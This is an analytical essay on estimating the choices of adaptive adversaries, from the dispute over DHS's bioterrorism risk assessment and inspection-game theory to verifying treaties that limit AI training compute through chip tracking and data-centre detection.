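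Lamparth and colleagues told the models what sort of people were on the team, including extreme cases such as pacifists and aggressive sociopaths, and the models' choices did not change significantly. To estimate the probability that a particular leader launches, an analyst needs a stand-in whose choices depend on who that leader is. All these experiments used older models, and a newer one might adjust its choices to the people described.

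Predicting a choice and acting it out are different tasks, so parity with professional forecasters does not settle the question either. A model might play a president badly and still estimate well what human players would do. Researchers could test this by asking models to forecast the moves of human teams in games whose results are still unpublished, so the models cannot have learned the answers in training. If the models forecast those moves well, the next test would be to forecast real decisions by named leaders and record the forecasts before the leaders chose.

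## What changes when the people being modelled can react to the model?

Forecasters who estimate whether a leader will launch usually assume that their estimate has no effect on the leader. That assumption is less safe with an adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who learns about the defences or the risk model itself and changes plans in response. If a government guards one target because analysts think terrorists will probably attack it, the terrorists may choose another. The analysts' probability is then wrong because the government acted on it. US risk analysts argued for several years over whether an event tree can account for such reactions.

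### The dispute over bioterrorism

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. It also commissioned an outside review of its method, which the National Research Council published in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. DHS had built an event tree with 18 stages, from how often a group starts an attack, through its choice of target and agent, to detection and medical treatment. Intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices. DHS then reported each agent's share of the total risk, because officials wanted to compare the agents.

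In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the Council objected that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities unrelated to the damage each choice would do. Terrorists pick the means and targets they expect to serve their aims. In its draft, the Council therefore wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

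The Council suggested three ways to derive the attacker's choice. The first was a decision tree in which terrorists always take the option that promises the most damage. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009), co-written by the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, models bioterrorism along these lines and contrasts natural and engineering hazards with opponents who can observe weaknesses and adapt. The second was a three-stage calculation: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the harm with what is in place. The third was to solve a game many times with randomly drawn payoffs and count how often each option came out best.

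In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) maintained that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when estimating probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a member of the Council's own committee, had argued at a 2007 meeting that analysts could do this. DHS added that the Council's alternatives assume terrorists know which choices would do the most damage. Even after years of work, the government's own models could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Terrorists act on the damage they expect, so the analyst has to find out what they believe as well as what they want.

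DHS added that a simpler method, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its ranking. This suggests that the ranking did not depend heavily on the mathematics, but it is not evidence that terrorists would make the choices the analysts expected. In public, DHS's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* said that the department valued the review and would adopt whatever was credible and substantiated.

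The argument then moved to the journals. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, defended PRA as a useful way to quantify terrorism risk and event trees as a way to divide up the possible scenarios. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, held that no single method was likely to be enough. They accepted that terrorists may adapt, but wrote that probabilities for terrorists' actions depend on the analyst's knowledge, just as probabilities for storms or machines do. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox disputed this last claim.

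Most of these people had a stake in the outcome. Steve Bennett had managed the assessment for DHS. Brown and Cox had helped write the Council's report, and Brown had also helped develop the three-stage calculation it recommended.

### Rankings that change what they rank

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) begins with an example in which the attacker knows the results of the defender's analysis. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and so chooses the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacks they rank as most likely will not happen, because the attacker knows the ranking.

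Another attacker has little idea which attack would work, so they try the one that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The ranking is then correct only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have predicted this attacker just as well as the experts' ranking did.

With attackers like these, a model's comparisons can be as unreliable as its totals. This is a serious problem for an assessment like DHS's, which reported only how the agents compared.

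Both of these attackers have read the defender's analysis, but DHS's report was classified. Secrecy would stop such attackers from using the ranking directly, though they could still learn from the defences the government built.

Secrecy also doesn't stop an attacker from waiting until a target is weak. Brown and Cox criticised a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who strikes as soon as the chance passes 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time, while one who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. An analyst who judged the target on an average day would estimate a 50% chance of success, which is too low for either attacker.

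### Two targets

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker knows nothing about the defender's analysis but can do some research. The attacker wants only to succeed and can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate on one target, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or split the defences, which cuts them to 200,000 at each target.

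A conventional analysis predicts attack B, since it is twice as likely to succeed, and recommends defending only B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then carries it out. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is

defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

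splitting the defences: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

So splitting the defences saves 36,000 more lives, although B is still the more likely target. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both attacks and chooses A if both would work. The expected deaths in each case are as follows.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Deaths if only B is defended | Deaths if defences are split |
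|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If research could move B's chance of success only to 40% or 80%, and A's only to 25% or 35%, B would always be the better option and the conventional advice would be right.

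Brown and Cox suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, because an attacker who researches both options has a 28% chance of finding that neither will work and giving up. They call this the lowest-risk case. It has the fewest attacks, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. With split defences, expected deaths are 144,000, compared with 120,000 when the attacker can learn nothing.

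### Why good calibration is not enough

The defender in this example is well calibrated. Attacks of type B really do work 60% of the time, and those of type A 30%. Suppose the defender also predicts correctly that the attacker will choose B with a probability of 60% and A with a probability of 40%. Multiplying these by the success rates gives

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 48%

as the chance of a successful attack. The true figure is 72%, because the attacker uses B only after learning that it will work:

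(0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 72%

The defender's 60% is accurate across all the occasions when someone might try B, but the attacker picks the occasions. The defender therefore needs the probability that B succeeds given that this attacker has chosen it, and cannot get that from B's success rate alone.

Historical records can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender knows only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know all of it.

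| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack A looks four times as likely to succeed as attack B, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But A's high success rate comes from the elite attackers, who have nearly always chosen it. Elite attackers and other attackers both succeed more often with B. If the new defences pushed every attacker into using B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

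### Planning for a range of probabilities

Brown and Cox propose robust optimisation. The defender lists all the attack probabilities consistent with what is known (the uncertainty set) and chooses the defence with the least bad worst case. In the two-target example, the set consists of the three pairs of probabilities in the table of expected deaths. The worst case is 612,000 expected deaths for defending only A, 342,000 for defending only B and 144,000 for splitting the defences, so the robust choice is to split.

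Splitting the defences is the cautious choice, but if the attacker can't do any useful research, it leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending only B. The defender could instead estimate the chance that the attacker can research B. If an attacker who can't research B can learn nothing at all, defending only B gives fewer expected deaths as long as that chance is below 62.5%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they object to assigning a probability to the attacker's choice without doing so.

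The choice between the two approaches depends on how much the defender knows. An intelligence service with good sources inside a group may be able to say whether the group can test its weapons in advance. Without such sources, a probability of 50% or 70% would be a guess, and the robust approach avoids relying on it. But someone still has to decide which cases belong in the uncertainty set. If the set leaves out something the attacker can do, the defender is not really protected. If it includes very unlikely cases, one of them may determine the whole defence.

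### Working out the attacker's choice

Adversarial risk analysis does give the attacker's choice a probability, but derives it from a model of the attacker's decision. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, describe it from the point of view of a defender who is uncertain about the attacker's aims and beliefs. The method has five steps:

1. The defender sets out their own options, the chance that an attack would succeed against each, and the utility of each outcome, a number for how good or bad it would be.
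2. The defender sets out the attacker's decision in the same way and assumes that the attacker will choose the option with the highest expected utility.
3. Because the defender does not know the attacker's utilities and beliefs, each gets a range of possible values, with some more likely than others.
4. A computer draws one value from each range and works out the attacker's best option. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs in which an option comes out best is the probability that the attacker will choose it.
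5. The defender uses these probabilities to find the defence with the highest expected utility.

In Rios and Rios Insua's example, DHS must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights. Terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what DHS has chosen. The defender thinks an attempt would succeed 10% of the time with marshals aboard and 80% of the time without them. The defender's utilities, which take account of the cost of marshals, are:

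| | Successful hijacking | No successful hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 |

The attackers may belong to either of two classes. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance that they belong to Class I, whose members can work through the defender's problem themselves. For them, a successful hijacking is worth between 50 and 100, a failed one is worth 0, and not trying is worth between 0 and 50. They put the chance of success below 50% with marshals aboard and above 50% without.

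In one run, the computer might draw a value of 90 for success and 15 for not trying, with a 20% chance of success against marshals and 70% without them. If this attacker thinks there is a 60% chance of marshals, the overall chance of success is (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 40%. An attempt is worth 0.4 × 90 = 36, which is more than 15, so the attacker tries. Another attacker with the same beliefs but values of 60 and 30 would not try, because an attempt would be worth only 24.

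After 10,000 runs, Rios and Rios Insua found that Class I attackers attempted a hijacking 84% of the time. The figure for Class II was 39%. Weighting the two classes gives

(0.8 × 0.84) + (0.2 × 0.39) = 75%

With this probability of an attempt, the expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without, so the defender should use them. If *q* is the probability of an attempt, the expected utility is 80 − 8*q* with marshals and 100 − 72*q* without, so marshals are the better choice when *q* is above about 31%. The defender would therefore make the same decision if all the attackers belonged to Class I or if they all belonged to Class II.

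The figures are invented, and Rios and Rios Insua do not test the method against real attacks. In practice, experts would still have to supply the ranges. But how much a group values a successful hijacking is a narrower question than whether it will attempt one, and specialists in the group's ideology and in airport security can each answer the part they know about.

The method also assumes that terrorists pursue their aims consistently. Rios and Rios Insua cite research that supports this and note that an analyst could use a different model of how terrorists choose. An earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema made the probability of each option proportional to its expected utility. If the attacker had two options, with expected utilities of 60 and 40, the attacker would choose the first 60% of the time. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises utility would always choose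 the first. In their method, the attacker's choice is uncertain only because the defender is unsure of the attacker's expected utilities.

### What they think we think

To decide whether to attack, the hijackers need to judge whether the defender is using marshals. Their judgement depends on how likely they think the defender considers an attack, which depends in turn on what they think the defender believes about them, and this reasoning could continue indefinitely.

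Rios and Rios Insua continue the regress of each side modelling the other only as far as the defender has information to add. For Class I attackers, the defender models how they would analyse the choice about marshals, including the utilities and probabilities they would attribute to the defender. The defender has no idea what probability of attack these attackers think it assigns, so it gives every value from 0 to 100% equal weight and the regress stops there. For Class II attackers, the regress stops one level earlier, because the defender knows nothing about how they reason and assumes they think there is about a 75% chance of marshals.

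The analyst should then check whether the final guess affects the decision. In this example, no guess could change it. Even in the most extreme case, where every Class I attacker is certain of meeting marshals, about 60% of them would still attempt a hijacking, given these inputs. The overall probability would then be about 56%, well above the 31% at which the decision changes. If the decision did depend on the guess, the defender would need more intelligence before relying on the result.

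Another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples shows why the deeper levels can matter. A defender has secretly divided resources equally between two sites. The attacker, who probably believes that Site 1 has more, will see any transfer between the sites and draw conclusions from it. An attack on a site fails with a probability equal to that site's share of the resources. The defender's best move is to transfer 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2. In the model, the attacker then has a 94% chance of choosing Site 2, which now has 65% of the resources, so the attack fails about 63% of the time. Without the transfer, it would fail 50% of the time.

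A larger transfer would make the attacker suspect that Site 1 had become the weaker site. The plan also depends on the defender being right about what the attacker believes. If the attacker strikes Site 1 after all, the attack will fail only 35% of the time.

### What game theory requires

Analysts can also use game theory to derive probabilities for an attacker's choice. They find an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Brown and Cox's two-target example can be changed so that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, cannot research either attack, and cannot see which defence is in place. If the defender always protected only B, the attacker would choose A. If the defender always split the defences, the attacker would choose B, and the defender would then do better by protecting only B.

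At the equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The defender splits the defences 80% of the time and concentrates them on B the other 20%, while the attacker chooses B 80% of the time and A 20%. Expected deaths are 108,000. Inspection games, in which a state may cheat on a treaty and an inspector may check, also often have equilibria in which both sides choose at random.

Nobody had to estimate the attacker's 80%, but the calculation assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options, aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows them too. Some games allow each side to have private information, but according to Rios and Rios Insua, the usual solution still assumes that both sides start from the same known probabilities about what that information might be. They consider this unrealistic in counterterrorism, where both sides try to hide what they know.

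The assumption matters more for predicting the attacker than for choosing the defence. The defender's mixture holds expected deaths to 108,000 whichever target the attacker chooses, so that limit applies even if the attacker has mistaken beliefs. But an attacker who wrongly thought A was almost certain to succeed would choose A every time, and the predicted 20% would be badly wrong.

Adversarial risk analysis requires only the defender's beliefs about the attacker, so it does not need common knowledge. Analysts have since applied it to problems other than hijacking. Rios and Rios Insua mention a study of how a shipowner could manage the risk of piracy off Somalia, and *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies it to monitoring the internet.

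### Can an event tree still be used?

Ezell and von Winterfeldt defined PRA broadly enough to include decision trees, and Ezell and colleagues discussed game theory among the tools for dealing with intelligent adversaries. Their best reply is therefore that the probability at a branch of an event tree can come from a model of the attacker's decision. The National Research Council itself accepts that these probabilities may come from expert opinion, equations or simulations. An analyst could use the 75% from the air marshal example as a branch probability.

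However, the analyst must recalculate the probability for each defence that the attacker can see. The 75% applies to attackers who do not know whether marshals are aboard. If Class I attackers did know, the example's inputs imply that about 60% would attempt a hijacking with marshals aboard and more than 99% without them. An event tree that used 75% in both cases would omit the deterrent effect of visible marshals, which might be the main reason for having them.

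The Council and Brown and Cox were right that a fixed probability for an attacker's choice can lead to the wrong defence, even when it comes from a well-calibrated expert. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers the complaint that they relied on toy examples by noting that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but a toy example cannot show how often the problem arises in practice, or that DHS ranked any biological agent wrongly in 2006.

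DHS and its defenders were right that analysts can take a terrorist's aims into account, and that a model of an attacker who always finds the most damaging option may be unrealistic. They did not show that the analysts' judgements were accurate. As Brown and Cox reply, analysts cannot account for information that terrorists have and analysts lack. If an analyst gives only a single figure, other people also cannot see the reasoning behind it, so they cannot work out how the figure should change when the defences change.

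Brown and Cox exaggerate when they claim that expert probabilities for the actions of foreign governments and fighters tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Proliferation experts did far better than that in forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored after up to 25 years, though the governments concerned were not choosing their actions to make the forecasts wrong.

Brown and Cox are more persuasive about how to test such predictions. The US military's research agency, DARPA, wanted a crisis-warning system with 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that a crude model could come close to that using little more than whether a country was already in conflict, its population and whether it had mountains. A model that only predicts that present conditions will continue will score well in most months but miss the start of every new conflict. A fair test of a model of terrorists would therefore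 have to include occasions when they changed their methods.

### From terrorists to nuclear states

The same approach can help with decisions by states. *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest, 2018) models an imaginary war in which a nuclear power, Red, invades an ally of Blue, another nuclear power. The tree shows the war from Red's point of view. Red decides whether to mobilise and whether to attack. If the attack stalls, Red can send more troops, use a tactical nuclear weapon or give up.

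The model treats Blue's responses as chance events, with the probabilities that Red would give them. If Blue has fully mobilised, Red thinks an attack has a 30% chance of overrunning Blue's forces. If the attack did overrun them, Red would see only a 1% chance of an immediate nuclear response. Red tries to limit military casualties, loss of credibility at home, loss of credibility abroad and the risk of nuclear escalation.

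In the model, Red is more likely to use nuclear weapons if its attack stalls, and also later in the war, after Blue has shown resolve by sending more troops. If Blue promises not to use nuclear weapons first, Red becomes more aggressive in the later stages. These results depend heavily on one deterrence specialist, who estimated the tree's probabilities in an interview.

Edmunds and colleagues vary the inputs and look for the points at which Red's best choice changes, which shows Blue which of Red's beliefs matter most. They do not calculate a probability that Red will use a nuclear weapon. An analyst could estimate one by asking several specialists for ranges for these inputs, drawing from the ranges repeatedly and counting how often a nuclear strike was Red's best option. The specialists might disagree as widely as the participants in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops did, but the analyst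 could see whether they disagreed about what Red wants, what Red expects Blue to do, or how well Red's army would fight.

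## How likely is a state to break an arms control or AI agreement?

A government that considers cheating on a treaty has to weigh what it could gain against the chance of getting caught and what would follow. Suppose a secret violation is worth *g* if it succeeds, getting caught costs *b*, and complying is worth 0. If inspectors would detect a violation with probability *D*, cheating is worth

(1 − *D*) × *g* − *D* × *b*

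on average. The government does better by complying when this is negative, which happens when

*D* > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives this compliance condition for agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If an undetected violation brings a gain of 1 and a detected one a penalty of 4, the threshold probability of detection is 20%, so inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss most of them. If the gain were 10, the threshold would be 71%.

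The condition gives a yes or no answer if the government's aims are known. An analyst can get a probability by treating the aims as uncertain, as in adversarial risk analysis. Suppose inspectors would detect 30% of violations, the penalty is 4, and the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The government then expects to benefit from cheating only if the gain is above about 1.7, so the probability that it cheats is about 14%.

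Inspectors sometimes accuse a state that has complied, which makes compliance less attractive. If that happens 10% of the time and the state loses 2 when it does, complying is worth −0.2 instead of 0, and the threshold in the first example rises from 20% to 24%.

Repeated inspections can turn a low chance of detection into a high one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data-protection auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in those checked. A given fault then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three. The same arithmetic applies to a treaty inspector who visits 8 of 20 sites, as long as the inspector picks the sites at random each year and the violation stays at the same site.

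Late detection may not deter a state, however. In one of Avenhaus's models, the state's gain from a violation grows until inspectors find it. Suppose the gain is 6 a year, the penalty is 4, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation. A state that cheats from January has a net gain of 6 − 4 = 2. A second thorough inspection in the middle of the year would limit any violation to six months, so cheating would bring a net loss of 1 (3 − 4 = −1).

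### When both sides choose at once

These calculations take the inspectors' effort as fixed. But inspections cost money, so an inspector who expects compliance would rather not inspect. In the simplest inspection game, the inspector and the state each choose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that an inspection costs 1 and always finds a violation, and that the inspector loses 50 if a violation goes undetected.

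| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −1, state −4 |
| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −50, state +1 |

If the inspector always inspected, the state would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the inspector never inspected, the state would cheat. So at the equilibrium both sides choose at random. If *p* is the chance of an inspection, the state is indifferent between cheating and complying when

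(1 − *p*) × 1 = *p* × 4, so *p* = 20%

If *q* is the chance of cheating, the inspector is indifferent when an inspection costs as much as the expected loss from not inspecting:

1 = *q* × 50, so *q* = 2%

Doubling the penalty to 8 cuts the inspection rate to 1 in 9, or about 11%. The state still cheats 2% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs. Undetected violations rise slightly, from 1.6% to 1.8% of occasions, because inspections are less frequent.

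Cheaper inspections reduce cheating in this game. If an inspection costs 0.5, the state cheats 1% of the time. Unreliable inspections increase cheating. If each inspection finds a violation only half the time, the inspector has to inspect 40% of the time, and the state cheats 4% of the time.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that in games of this kind it is a mistake to treat the other player's behavior as a fixed probability. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat police patrols the way someone deciding whether to take an umbrella treats rain, because the police respond to how much people speed, while the weather does not depend on who goes out. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

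An analyst who put a fixed 20% chance of detection into an event tree would wrongly predict full compliance when the penalty doubled, because the expected penalty would then clearly outweigh the gain from cheating. In the game, the inspector responds to the higher penalty by inspecting less, and the state cheats as often as before.

Tsebelis applied the argument to crime, regulation and economic sanctions. As indirect evidence, he cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This support is weak because studies can easily miss an effect that exists. A more direct test would be to check whether police patrol less after penalties rise, as the game predicts.

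Tsebelis accepted that a harsher penalty could reduce violations for a while, until the police noticed and cut their patrols. If a treaty fixes the number of inspections, the inspectors cannot cut them, and the reduction in violations could last as long as the treaty.

### Inspectors who commit first

The result changes if the inspector can announce an inspection rate in advance and be believed, which Avenhaus calls inspector leadership. If the inspector in the example announced a rate of 21%, cheating would be worth (0.79 × 1) − (0.21 × 4) = −0.05, so the state would comply every time. The inspector would spend 0.21 on average, whereas inspections and undetected violations together cost 1 at the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A higher penalty would now help too. If it doubled, a rate of 12% would be enough to secure compliance.

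The inspector's promise to inspect is hard to keep because, once the state complies, each inspection looks like wasted money and the inspector is tempted to skip it. A treaty that obliges an independent agency to carry out a set number of inspections would reduce the temptation. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the approach to repeated inspections with false alarms and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the state still complies.

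The equilibrium can change when the two sides move in turn, as they do with sanctions, where the target first decides whether to break a rule. Tsebelis held that it stays the same, but it can change if an inspector moves first and cannot go back on an announced inspection rate. It can also change if a violation would be visible to the other side, which would then prefer to punish it. In that case, a state that expects to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the violation will comply.

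Real people and governments may not behave as the equilibrium predicts. Avenhaus compares a similar model with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. According to the model, passengers should dodge fares just often enough for the fines to pay for the inspectors. The rate of checks roughly matched the model, but the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost, so inspectors caught about half as many people as predicted. Avenhaus suggests this was because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and because passengers differ in how often and when they travel.

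Passengers in Munich make this choice every day and can learn from the results. A government may decide whether to build a secret weapons plant once in a generation, so it has little chance to learn the equilibrium by trial and error. The 2% in the example is therefore a poor forecast of what any particular state will do.

In *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of their 1996 book *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty observe that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. The leadership model predicts this, but a 2% rate of cheating would look much the same. Inspectors in that model catch only a fifth of violations, so a count of known cases would put the rate at 0.4%.

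Arms control officials have often objected to game theorists' assumption that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated.

### What an alarm should change

Inspectors rarely find an illegal weapon in plain view, and more often have to decide how much a suspicious reading or a missing record changes the probability that the state is cheating. The National Academies point out that this calculation has to include both false alarms and missed violations.

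Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% probability that a state is cheating. The monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of cases when a state cheats and in 5% of cases when it complies. Out of 1,000 such cases, 20 involve cheating, and 16 of these set off an alarm. The other 980 involve compliance, and 49 of these also set off an alarm. After an alarm, the probability of cheating is therefore

16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

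If there is no alarm, it falls to 4 / (4 + 931), or about 0.4%.

After an alarm from a fairly good system, the state is still probably complying. A second alarm with an independent cause would raise the probability of a violation to 84%. The second alarm would raise it much less if both might come from the same innocent source, such as a legal factory that resembles a banned one.

A state faces no penalty for a violation until other governments believe it happened and respond. Requiring stronger evidence therefore protects innocent states but weakens deterrence. If governments wait for two independent alarms instead of acting on a 25% probability of a violation, the chance that a cheater faces a penalty falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

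### Risk assessment at the negotiating table

In the inspection game, the cheating rate depends on how much an undetected violation would harm the inspector. The 50 in the example is invented, but for a real treaty an analyst would have to estimate how much a violation raises the risk of war. The May 2024 article on formal risk assessment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that risk assessments could supply such inputs to game theory.

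A negotiator could use the article's fault tree for nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons to compare possible agreements. In an invented example, the yearly chance of use is 0.1% through error and 0.2% through intention. Miscalculation requires high tension (10%), a false belief during that tension that an attack is coming (5%), and a failure to correct the belief (50%), which together add 0.25%, for a total of about 0.55%. A hotline that halved the failures to correct false beliefs would lower the total to about 0.43%, while halving the risk of error would lower it only to 0.5%.

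The article also describes a use for the tree without numbers. For example, some analysts think hypersonic weapons make war less likely, because a country whose weapons would survive an attack has less reason to strike first. Others think using the conventional versions in battle would make it easier to use the nuclear ones. If each side draws its own tree, negotiators can see which branch they disagree about. If they cannot agree on probabilities, they can still rank events by likelihood.

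However, sharing a tree might reveal what a government knows or fears, and an opponent who wanted to delay the talks could dispute one minor branch after another.

The larger problem is that nobody has shown the method works in arms control. The article says it lacks an "existence proof", a convincing case in which formal risk assessment helped negotiators, and that its own tree is too simple to serve as one. Attempts in the 1960s to apply game theory to arms control had only limited success. The article proposes that an organisation sponsor a full test on one issue, with analysts working alongside current decision-makers or former negotiators. For now, the main argument for the method is its record in other fields, such as nuclear power.

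### Verifying limits on AI

The same questions arise for proposed agreements to limit AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limiting the size of training runs, tracking AI chips, checking how their owners use them, and banning research that advances towards superintelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the proposal prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

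Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring known chips to work, since inspectors could cut a site's power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Finding hidden chips is harder, especially in smaller facilities.

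| Computing power | Electricity use | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

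One of the few measured detection rates comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With only four cases, the true detection rate for small sites could be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. The result for large sites may overstate how many the program would detect under a treaty, because nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

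Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one on a map. The research group Epoch AI, which catalogues data centres from public sources, says some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

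A cluster too small for satellites to recognise could still break the proposed limit. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

False alarms make small sites even harder to find. Suppose one hidden facility lies among 20,000 ordinary data centres, and inspectors use a test with the same error rates as the monitoring system above. The test would flag about 1,000 ordinary sites and have an 80% chance of flagging the hidden one. Each flagged site would therefore have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the hidden facility.

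### Estimates and assumptions

Governments could also use sales records to search for the chips themselves. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This estimate uses real production data, but an inspector who knows who owns a chip does not always know where it is.

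The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, describes a deal called Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. With today's stock, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, less than a third of Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess and says team members had different intuitions about it.

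Researchers have ranked many other methods without estimating how often they would succeed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, ordered by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates methods such as spying and power grid monitoring by feasibility, but a feasible method may not be effective. Governments could quickly start to monitor the grid, but Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s need only about 130 MW, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers might supply off the grid.

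*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a project spread over many small sites. Whistleblowing is itself a decision step, and its frequency probably varies greatly between countries. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether inspectors could detect data centres on the seabed, which it says nobody had seriously investigated before. Inspectors have even less to look for when a government promises to behave in a certain way, such as keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

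Other detection probabilities are assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that hide a nuclear weapons programme and technologies that reveal it, and assumes a 50% chance of detection when the two are evenly matched. This is a convenient starting point for studying how an advantage on either side changes the odds, but it is not an estimate of the chance of catching a real programme.

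### How much detection would deter an AI breakout?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, considers an agreement enforced by mechanisms built into chips. With their inputs, the agreement is stable if the first country to defect would have less than a 74% chance of winning the AI race. One input is a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination. They chose this figure partly because the median respondent in a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

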